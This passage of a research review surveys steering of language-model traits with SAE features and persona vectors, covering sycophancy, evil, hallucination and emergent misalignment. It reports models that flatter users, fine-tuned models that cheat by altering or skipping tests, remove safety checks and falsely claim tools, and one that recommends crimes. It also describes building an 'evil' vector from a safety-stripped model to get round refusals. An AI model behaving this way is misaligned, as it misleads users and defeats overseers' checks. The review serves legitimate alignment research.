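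### Extreme strengths and simpler vectors

Clamping the praise feature to 5 times its observed maximum is a very large change. Even on a token where the feature is already at that maximum, clamping adds four times that amount. The researchers clamped the feature at every token, so the clamp was already in effect while the model processed the user's claim about the roses.

Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed such extreme values because clamping raises one feature without the others that usually activate with it. For grovelling praise, those might be features for royalty, gratitude and exclamations. If so, raising the whole group to ordinary strengths should work about as well as raising one feature to an extreme, but they don't report testing this. Another possible explanation is that a large enough intervention produces the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally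 use. The experiments on past-tense and translation vectors suggest this can happen.

The researchers compared SAE features with mean-difference vectors in seven cases, including sycophancy and secrecy. The vectors for gender bias and agreement worked about as well as the features. The other five, for sycophancy, secrecy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, did not steer the model usefully, even though the researchers adjusted each vector's strength by hand, increasing it when nothing happened and reducing it when the model produced nonsense.

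The most likely reason is that each vector was built from very few examples, since Panickssery and colleagues had already steered sycophancy with vectors built from hundreds of pairs. The SAE's practical advantage was that a researcher could find a usable direction with one or two prompts after a single expensive training run.

### What the researchers warned against

The study repeatedly cautions against treating these features as signs of danger. The researchers weren't surprised to find them, because the model had learned from many stories about yes-men, traitors and killer robots, and they thought the features' mere existence shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how dangerous models are. Anthropic's announcement says the presence of the praise feature means that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

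When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They said this may have forced the model to do something it had been trained to resist strongly, and noted that it didn't mean the model would say such things in normal operation.

They were equally careful about features that become active without any intervention. When they asked the model about itself, the active features included ones for ghosts, for people who say "I'm fine" insincerely, and for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. There are harmless explanations for this. A model could use its representation of dangerous AI to explain that it was trained to be harmless, or its representation of emotions to say that it has none.

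Anthropic's announcement went further, arguing that because steering changed behaviour in the expected way, the features were probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The steering experiments don't establish that much, since a feature can have the expected effect at 5 times its maximum and still do little at ordinary strengths. One caveat in the study was that a feature's effects could differ from what the texts that activate it would suggest. The researchers reported seeing no evidence of this, but Anthropic found evidence of it five months later.

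### The October 2024 follow-up

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) tested quantitatively whether steering the same model reliably changed its behaviour across many questions, and how much it impaired the model's abilities. The tests used 29 features from the largest SAE, mostly related to social bias and politics. The full list, in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024), contains none of the five features in the table above. It does include two features for agreement and one for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind, but the tests measured social bias, political opinions and knowledge, so they don't show whether any of the three makes the model more sycophantic.

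The researchers tried nine steering strengths between −20 and 20. They measured the loss of ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. To their surprise, this was true of all 29 features on MMLU, and the results on PubMedQA were similar.

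An example in the appendix gives an idea of what happens beyond the limit. Durmus and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and", while steering a feature for awareness of gender bias:

- At 0, the model offered several endings, in which the nurse was sometimes "he" and sometimes "she".
- At 5, it used "she" and added a remark about nursing being a historically female profession.
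- At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about women in elementary school teaching.

If the same range applies to features from the smaller SAE, the praise and secrecy demonstrations were at the edge of that range, and the Golden Gate Bridge and hatred demonstrations, at 10 and 20, were well outside it.

Within the usable range, some features had the effects expected from their names. Raising a feature for left-wing ideology cut the share of anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost zero. Features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on that test, while the multiple-perspectives feature left it about the same.

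Other effects were harder to predict. Moving the gender-bias-awareness feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, although one might expect more awareness of bias to reduce it. The same change raised the age bias score by 13%, even though text about age doesn't necessarily activate the feature. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9 points. The smaller figure could be partly noise, because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples per question.

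Anthropic concluded that the contexts that activate a feature need not match the feature's effects, and that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. This conclusion was clearly more cautious in tone than the May announcement.

However, steering may not cause all of these side effects. Durmus and colleagues also tried prompting the model to take a position on abortion. It gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when prompted to generally support abortion rights and 51.5% of the time when prompted to generally oppose abortion, a bigger side effect than the one from steering. One plausible explanation is that the model has learned which opinions people tend to hold together, so pushing it towards one, by steering or prompting, makes it write like someone who also holds the others. In that case, the feature for opposing abortion might work more like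 a persona feature than its label suggests.

### How the two studies do on the five claims

The evidence linking these features to their concepts comes largely from reading the texts that activate each feature most. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how well texts fitted a feature's description, for a random sample of features and for four with easy topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science. The random sample scored better than the model's neurons. Among the four, the strongest activations fitted well and the weaker ones less so. The researchers did not report such scores for the praise or secrecy features. They also found it hard to measure how often a feature is inactive when its concept is present, so the praise feature might be inactive during most of the flattery that Claude's users would recognise.

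The May study's evidence for sufficiency is one striking answer per feature, with no rates. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate successful steering, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. The October study measured effects over whole sets of questions, though for different features. Outside Anthropic, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the basic procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and they had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes.

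The May study did not compare its persona features with random or unrelated directions of the same size, so it provides almost no evidence that the effects were specific to those features. A random direction is unlikely to produce extravagant praise of a user, which is slight evidence of specificity, but a feature for excitement or politeness might have produced milder praise. The October study ran all 29 features through the same tests, which made this kind of comparison possible, and the immigration feature did badly.

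Neither study shows that a persona feature is necessary for the behaviour it is named after. The May study comes closest with a feature for errors in code. When this feature was set to −5 times its maximum, the model read a program with a bug and predicted the output that a correct version would have given. However, such a large subtraction could have suppressed the error message in some other way. Praise would have been harder to test even with a proper ablation, because the unsteered model didn't flatter the user on the prompt about the roses.

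That unsteered answer is also the only direct evidence in the praise demonstration of how the model tends to behave, and it suggests that Claude 3 Sonnet would correct this particular user. The forgetting prompt suggests a tendency to make a false claim, since the model did so reliably without intervention, but only in response to an odd request, and it may simply have been playing along. Templeton and colleagues were more interested in when such features become active than in the fact that they exist, but left most of that work to later studies.

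## Controlled experiments on sycophancy and other traits

In the persona vectors study, which Anthropic published in August 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues scored a model's answers to many questions rather than relying on single demonstrations. They also automated most of the work, so other groups could easily reuse the method. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

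### From a description to a vector

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, reused the extraction procedure on the same two models and describe most of its details:

1. Starting from a description of the trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts. There are also 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. One of them asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
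2. The model under study answers 20 of the questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 answers. The researchers keep the other 20 questions for testing.
3. A grader model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard answers that did not follow their prompt.
4. For each layer, they take the difference between the two groups' mean activations.
5. They steer at every fourth layer and keep the one that works best. In Qwen2.5-7B this was layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. In Llama it was layer 16 for all three.

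*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) shows how little training a model needs before this works. The researchers applied the procedure to 17 snapshots of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its pre-training. A model at that stage has not learned to follow system prompts, so they described a character instead ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue the story. The discarding in step 3 was essential because early snapshots often wrote nonsense or ignored the description.

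The method produced working vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model still made its answers more evil or sycophantic, which fits the persona selection model. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pre-training. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore steer the same trait, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the model's only direction for that trait.

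### How far the vectors move a trait, and at what cost

When Chen and colleagues added the vectors, the models started discussing unethical acts, flattering the user or inventing information, depending on the vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, later measured the size of such effects in two newer models. Raising the multiplier $\alpha$ from 0 to 2.5 increased the hallucination score by 39 points out of 100 in Qwen3-8B, and the sycophancy score by 33 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These are averages over several layers, so the effect at the best layer was at least as large.

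Izawa and colleagues also scored coherence from 0 to 100 and measured how strongly each trait could be expressed while coherence stayed at 80 or above. In Qwen2.5-7B, the usual method of steering the residual stream reached average trait scores of only 14 for evil and 23 for sycophancy within that limit. Much higher scores were possible, but the text became less coherent. Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed one. For hallucination, part of the drop occurs because the coherence grader also marks answers down for made-up content.

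The evidence on whether steering harms general ability is mixed. Anthropic fine-tuned models on data that gave them bad traits, then subtracted the vectors while the models ran. This reduced the traits but lowered scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the 2024 tests. Izawa and colleagues steered models without such fine-tuning, and their MMLU scores changed by less than half a percentage point for every trait except hallucination. The scores stayed stable even at steering strengths that made the models' free-form answers incoherent, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model is usable.

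### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that coherence suffers because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, much of it irrelevant to the trait, so they looked for a narrower place to intervene. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own vector to the residual stream. The researchers tracked the persona vector across layers and found that its direction changed sharply after one attention layer, the 20th in Qwen and the 14th in Llama, and then stayed roughly constant.

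They scored each head $i$ in that layer by how much it contributed to the layer's own persona vector:

$$s_i = v_i \cdot v_{\text{attn}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the difference between head $i$'s average output on answers with the trait and on answers without it, and $v_{\text{attn}}$ is the same difference for the whole attention layer. The six traits tested were evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a "loser" persona that is always helpless. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits, and the paper calls them style modulation heads.

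Steering only these three heads usually gave a better trade-off between trait control and coherence than steering the residual stream. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score at acceptable coherence rose from 18 to 61. The researchers compared five places to intervene, amplifying and suppressing each trait, for a total of 12 conditions per model. The heads did best in 11 conditions in Qwen and 9 in Llama. In Llama, steering the residual stream just after the attention layer worked better for amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, it scored 56, compared with 39 for the heads.

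The team also tested whether high-scoring heads were necessary for a trait. They used system prompts to tell Qwen to show the trait, then set these heads to zero, starting with the three in layer 20 and continuing in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU held steady, and ablating random heads did not have this effect. However, this experiment only tested traits the model was told to show. Since the same heads matter for evil and for humour, they may carry out instructions about style in general, and a model that flatters people unprompted might do so through other heads. In two bigger models, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, such heads were spread more widely, over several layers.

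### What fine-tuning adds

The persona vectors study's most important result on dispositions came from fine-tuning rather than steering. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on many datasets, including some designed to produce bad traits. One dataset contained school maths problems with mistakes in the answers, and training on it made the model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Across the fine-tuned models, the shift in a model's activations along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the model showed that trait after training.

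These models were tested without an added vector, so the trait scores measure the model's own behaviour, $P(B \mid s)$ in the earlier notation. The activations shifted only as much as training had moved them, which avoids the problem of artificially large changes. If a direction found beforehand keeps predicting how models will behave without intervention, it is related to their dispositions, which injection alone can't show.

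This correlation does not show that the shift along the vector causes the change in behaviour. Training might change the behaviour through another mechanism and move the activations along the vector as a side effect. The flawed maths data also raised all three traits at once, so a shift along the evil vector would probably predict sycophancy too. A high correlation therefore does not necessarily mean that the vector is specific to its trait.

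Two interventions suggest that the vector has a causal effect on the trait. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also made the model somewhat less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards prevented much of the trait from developing, with little or no loss of ability. Anthropic compares this second method to a vaccine. The explanation is that the added vector already shifts the activations in the direction that training on the bad data would, so training changes the weights less to produce that shift.

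The study also predicted changes before any training took place. For each example in a dataset, the researchers compared the answer it contained, $y_i$, with the answer $y'_i$ that the model itself would have given:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{a}(y_i) - \bar{a}(y'_i)\right)\cdot \hat{v}$$

A large $\Delta$ means that the dataset's answers lie further along the persona vector than the model's own. The paper tested this by sorting samples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations by $\Delta$. Training on the samples with the highest values produced more of the trait than training on random samples, and training on those with the lowest values usually produced less. This held even after another language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples were hard to spot by reading, such as requests for romantic or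 sexual roleplay, which scored high on the sycophancy vector.

The trait scores came from questions written to bring out the trait. The fine-tuned models may behave differently in ordinary conversations.

### Whether sycophancy is one trait

Chen and colleagues used a single vector for sycophancy, but the word covers several behaviours. A model can accept a false claim, praise the user excessively, or do both. It can also agree with a user who is right, which looks the same as sycophancy unless one knows the facts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* built separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, praise and genuine agreement. Its main dataset pairs sums and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew with user claims that were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

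In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vectors for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical in the first ten layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, so the two kinds of agreement had become distinct in the model's activations. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

Steering with each vector mostly changed the behaviour it was built for. The table gives the average change in percentage points over all layers, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. The effects were much larger than these averages at the layers where steering worked well, because the averages include many layers where it did little.

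| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (other: 1.0) | 8.7 (other: 0.4) | 9.3 (other: 0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (other: 1.5) | 4.1 (other: 0.2) | 3.9 (other: 0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (other: 0.6) | 7.6 (other: 2.2) | 38.8 (other: 7.9) |

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is good. The main test for separating the two kinds of agreement is weaker than the table suggests. The unsteered model accepted practically every true claim and no false ones, so the researchers could only push sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. The results would look just as selective if both vectors controlled agreement in general. Adding agreement would change only the model's answers to false claims, since it already accepted the true ones, and removing agreement would change only its answers to true claims, since it already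 rejected the false ones.

The same paper's tests on harder questions are more informative because the model's answers could change more. On questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, the unsteered Qwen3 30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. The sycophantic agreement vector changed this behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other, and the ratio for the genuine agreement vector was 2.9. In five-turn conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, the sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine one. The two vectors had similar effects on how many times the model changed its position, raising the number by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. The two kinds of agreement seem to be partly separable.

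*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tested whether steering could reduce sycophancy in Llama 3 8B without making the model contrary. It used pairs of opposite opinions, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". A model that agrees with both is following the user. Steering cut the rate of agreement on these topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. But it also cut agreement with well-established facts by 14%, from 96%, and made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round. Steering had a larger effect on topics where the model had more readily agreed with both sides, and this relationship also held for 12 new topics (r = 0.84).

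The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The dual-stance vector was the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, whether or not the user was right, and was applied at layer 8 of 32. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found mainly a general agreement signal in early layers. Its vector contrasted sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement. In the dual-stance study, activations differed between sycophantic and genuine agreement, but the vector was not built to use that difference.

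*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual sycophancy, where a model gives in on a fact, with opinion sycophancy, where it gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for the two were very similar (cosine 0.84), and each steered the other behaviour about as well as its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.11), and the opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, compared with only 19 for the factual vector. Steering Llama with both vectors, each at its own strength, reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 14% and 11% for a single combined vector.

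*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* studied models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. After answering a trivia question correctly, they switched to a wrong answer over 40% of the time when the user objected. A mean-difference vector from the activations just before the second answer seemed to predict which answers would change, with an AUROC of 0.81 in a pilot on one of the models. (AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On questions not used to compute the vector, the best AUROC was only 0.58. The same method detected perfectly whether the user had objected, so it was capable of finding a direction. A direction for giving in may still exist in larger models or elsewhere in the network. The paper cites *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, in which steering with residual-stream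 directions worked poorly and steering a few attention heads in the middle layers worked much better.

A single vector can steer sycophancy even if sycophancy is several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* shows mathematically that when the examples mix several behaviours, the mean-difference vector overlaps with the direction for each of them, so steering with it shifts them all a little. The success of such a vector is therefore no evidence that the behaviours share a mechanism.

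### Contrastive activation addition and the sceptic's vector

Researchers often compare new methods with contrastive activation addition (CAA), developed by Panickssery and colleagues. Its multiple-choice pairs don't remove every accidental difference. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, an early forum post, broke down a sycophancy vector of this kind in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini into three SAE features. The first responded to answers (some of them incorrect), the second perhaps to repeated phrases, and the third to the multiple-choice format. When the researchers steered with only these features, the model used words of agreement but rejected the opinion of a user who recommended candy for every meal, replying, "Yes, I agree that eating candy for every meal is not a good idea".

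Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, asked whether a vector for steering sycophancy needs to come from sycophancy data. They took vectors for general roles from the library Lu and colleagues made for the Assistant Axis. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. Three roles involve doubt or scrutiny: Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. They compared the role vectors with a CAA vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

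In each of the test's 300 philosophy questions, a user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. The researchers showed each question with the options in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. They measured the log-odds of the matching answer, $\log p(\text{matching}) - \log p(\text{other})$, and how often the model preferred it. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B preferred the matching answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84% of the time. The table shows how steering changed the log-odds and, in brackets, the percentage-point change in how often the model preferred the matching answer.

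| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

The three roles had on average 68% of CAA's effect on log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. When measured by the sycophancy rate, they slightly outdid CAA in Gemma but had only about 62% of its effect in Qwen, mainly because the Judge vector weakened many sycophantic preferences without reversing them. "About as good as CAA" is a fair summary for Gemma, but for Qwen it depends on the measure.

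The comparison with random vectors also weakens the result for Qwen. Random vectors reduced the log-odds by 0.76 on average and varied so much that the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond their mean. CAA did no better when compared with random vectors at its own strength. Part of the apparent anti-sycophancy effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and the three role vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond their mean.

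An early abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* reported that the role vectors, unlike CAA, kept the model accurate when the user was right. The revised paper withdraws this claim. The evidence came from Qwen's answers to eight true and eight false claims, graded by a keyword search. The search counted only 9 of the 16 CAA answers as correct and marked one that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. When an AI grader reread the answers, CAA, Skeptic, Judge and the unsteered model all scored 16 out of 16, while three Devil's Advocate answers remained unclear. With only eight true claims, even a perfect score on them is compatible with an underlying error rate as high as 31% at the 95% level.

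Steering towards agreeable roles (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator) didn't make the models much more sycophantic. In Gemma, the log-odds of a sycophantic answer rose by only 0.03 on average. Qwen was already so sycophantic that it had little room to get worse, and the Pacifist vector made its output degenerate into repetition. Perhaps the ordinary assistant is already about as accommodating as a peacekeeper, so steering it towards that role changes little. A role's name also doesn't reliably predict its vector's effect. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in both models, but in Qwen they did so only when the researchers subtracted them.

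All the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Kelkar and colleagues do not conclude from this that the role vectors work through a different mechanism from the CAA vector, since two different changes at one layer can have the same effect on later layers.

### An inventory of 53 traits

Most of these experiments chose traits that researchers expected to be steerable. Zeng and colleagues tried 53, from four areas: how a therapist behaves, general style and personality, teaching young children, and carrying out tasks as an agent. For each trait they measured the baseline score $B$ without steering and the average gain $\Delta$ at the highest strength, then sorted the traits as follows:

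- Natural: $B \geq 70$ and $\Delta \leq 10$. The model already shows the trait, and steering adds little.
- Steerable: $B < 70$ and $\Delta \geq 10$. The model shows less of the trait, and steering increases it.
- Intractable: $B < 70$ and $\Delta \leq 10$, or the procedure yields no usable vector.

| Area | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
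|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and no vector for evil |
| Teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Sycophancy and sarcasm were steerable in both models. Natural traits tended to be ones developers want, such as empathy and resourcefulness. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of the 17 therapist traits were desirable, and the labels matched those judgements for 16. Steering affected exaggerated styles most, above all hyperbole.

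Of the three labels, "natural" comes closest to describing a disposition, because it depends mainly on what the model does without intervention. But it is based only on questions written to bring out the trait, and its rule counts even a large drop in score as a gain below 10. Adding the humour vector to gpt-oss-20b lowered its humour score by 27 points, which suggests a faulty vector more than a firmly established sense of humour. The "steerable" label is even less informative about disposition, since it covers anything from a trait the model never shows to one with a baseline of 69.

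The study had no random vectors for comparison, so some of the gains may not be specific to the trait. The grader, gpt-oss-20b, marked its own answers in half of the experiments. Its scores followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a separate model, but that check can't rule out a bias towards its own writing.

### What "intractable" shows

A trait can end up in the intractable group because the model has no representation of it, because the vector is poor, or because the model refused to write the examples needed to build the vector. The last of these happened with evil in gpt-oss-20b, which refused whenever the system prompt called for evil answers, leaving no examples to average.

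Zeng and colleagues got around this by using a published version of gpt-oss-20b with much of its safety training undone, which did write evil answers. They built a vector from those answers and added it to the original model. At the best layer and the highest strength, the average evil score reached 62 out of 100. This trait had therefore seemed "intractable" because the extraction had failed. The standard deviation was 44 points, so many answers must have scored near one end of the scale or the other. Some of the remaining refusals began in the model's written reasoning, which moved towards harmful content, identified it as harmful and then changed course.

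The transfer doesn't settle whether the original model had an evil direction of its own. The two models share most of what they learned, so the vector may have activated a representation that both contain. Or it may have introduced a change that the other model acquired when its safety training was undone. Measuring the original model's activations along the vector while it reads stories about cruel characters would help decide between these explanations. If the activations are no stronger than on neutral stories, the second explanation becomes more likely.

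No comparable test exists for the remaining intractable traits, one in Qwen3-8B and five in gpt-oss-20b. Their baseline scores show how much the models expressed each trait on those questions. The failure to steer them adds little information, because steering might have worked with a better set of examples, at another layer or on a few attention heads.

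## Comparing models before and after harmful fine-tuning: toxic and sarcastic persona features

In the experiments so far, researchers named a trait and then looked for a direction that controls it. They can also start with a model whose behaviour has gone wrong and look for the features that changed along with the behaviour. Emergent misalignment suits this approach because the change in behaviour is dramatic and easy to produce.

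In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. They discovered that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even argued for enslaving humans. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, while the original model began with freelance work.

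Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found the same effect in many fields. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one (such as telling someone never to see a doctor) and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

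### Searching 2.1 million features

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what these models had in common internally. Their procedure had six steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that exists before post-training.
2. They ran the original chat model and the fine-tuned ones on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and averaged each feature's strength over all tokens outside the system prompt.
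3. They ranked the features by how much the average rose, $\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$, and took the top 1,000.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, always by 0.4 times the typical length of an activation.
5. For the 40 most promising features, they adjusted the strength individually so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.
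6. They subtracted these ten from the fine-tuned models to see whether misalignment fell.

The ranking in step 3 averages over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. A feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise. None of the nine features that rose more than #10 are in the final ten, which shows why the steering steps were needed. A feature can rise for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Where the averages include the models' own answers, it can also rise only because those answers have become nastier.

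### A toxic character and three sarcastic ones

Feature #10 steered GPT-4o towards misalignment more strongly than any other feature. In web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Examples include two German airmen laughing about the people they shot at in the Second World War, a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction, and a man boasting about a four-step system for seducing women. Many of the ten features, including this one, respond to the tone of a whole passage more than to particular words.

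In chat logs, feature #10 responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and especially to those that involve playing a rule-breaking character. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary instructions. The feature's peak strength distinguished character-based jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. This is good evidence that the feature relates to a type of character and not just to harmful subject matter. They called the feature "toxic persona".

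The next three features all relate to sarcasm. Feature #89 is active on long passages of deliberately bad advice, such as a mock guide for executives who want to create a hostile workplace. Feature #31 is active where a text reports somebody else's sarcasm, as when a journalist describes a politician's sarcastic dig at a rival party. Feature #55 is active on sarcastic lines from characters in fiction and in comic dialogue. In chat logs, all three are most active on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Their directions are more alike than those of randomly chosen features, but they are not duplicates.

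Three of the remaining six features are also close to sarcasm. One responds to descriptions of what not to do, one to understatement and one to scathing reviews. The last three respond to conflict in fiction, miscellaneous narration and first-person narrative.

Sarcasm plays a large part in a model turning malicious. Satire is one of the few kinds of writing on the web in which people give terrible advice confidently and at length, so a model that learns to produce such advice might well draw on what it knows about satire.

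### Different features, different kinds of misbehaviour

A single misalignment score doesn't show what kind of bad answers a model gives. Wang and colleagues therefore used a wider set of 179 prompts to score each steered or fine-tuned model on twelve measures. The table gives notable results for the toxic feature and the three sarcastic ones.

| Feature | Results when amplified in GPT-4o |
|---|---|
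| #10, toxic persona | 57% misaligned overall; 54% on illegal recommendations; 0% on factual errors |
| #89, sarcastic advice | More illegal recommendations than #10 |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | 22% on factual errors |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | 59% satirical or absurd answers; more illegal recommendations than #10 |

The toxic persona feature made the model give criminal advice but left its factual answers correct, while feature #31 made it get facts wrong. So the features cause different kinds of bad behavior. Their labels are only a rough guide to these effects, though. Someone who knew only the labels would probably have expected the toxic persona to produce more criminal advice than the sarcastic features, but it didn't.

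The grading rules may explain part of that surprise. The grader had a separate category for obviously satirical or absurd answers, but its instructions excluded anything harmful from that category, even if the model seemed to be joking. A sarcastic suggestion to rob a bank therefore counts as misaligned. This rule is sensible for a chatbot whose users might take such an answer literally, but it means that a high score for a sarcasm feature can't distinguish dark humour from malice.

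Satirical answers also don't count towards the 10% limit on incoherent answers. In the steering experiments, an answer counted as incoherent only if it was garbled or off topic, so a feature such as #55 could turn most answers into jokes and still meet the limit.

None of the nine fine-tuned models misbehaved in the same proportions as a model steered with any single feature. The model trained on insecure code differed most from the rest. The proportions would be expected to match if bad training simply switched on one character, so the mismatch suggests that several features contribute, perhaps along with changes outside the ten. Some of the mismatch could also come from steering itself, since a large push along one direction only crudely imitates many small changes to a model's weights. OpenAI called steering a "blunt instrument" that sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

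Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and feature #55 was considerably more active in them. This fits the idea that cartoonishly bad advice resembles satire, but the evidence is only suggestive because the comparison used one trained model per dataset.

### Steering up, steering down and just measuring

The more strongly #10 was amplified in the original GPT-4o, the more misaligned the model became, and its answers took on the style of a comically evil villain. When asked to design a religion, the steered model recommended controlling followers from childhood and keeping them in fear. Subtracting #10 from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. It almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but left a good deal in the one trained on bad legal advice.

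Even without steering, the rise in feature #10's activity after training perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all nine kinds of data. This was partly expected, because the ranking was based on nine of the same models. But #10 also rose in the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which the ranking did not use.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheat, for example by altering or skipping the tests meant to check the code. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but feature #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, it more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. Like the earlier result from training data with 5% bad examples, this suggests that the feature can reveal a disposition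 that a small set of questions misses.

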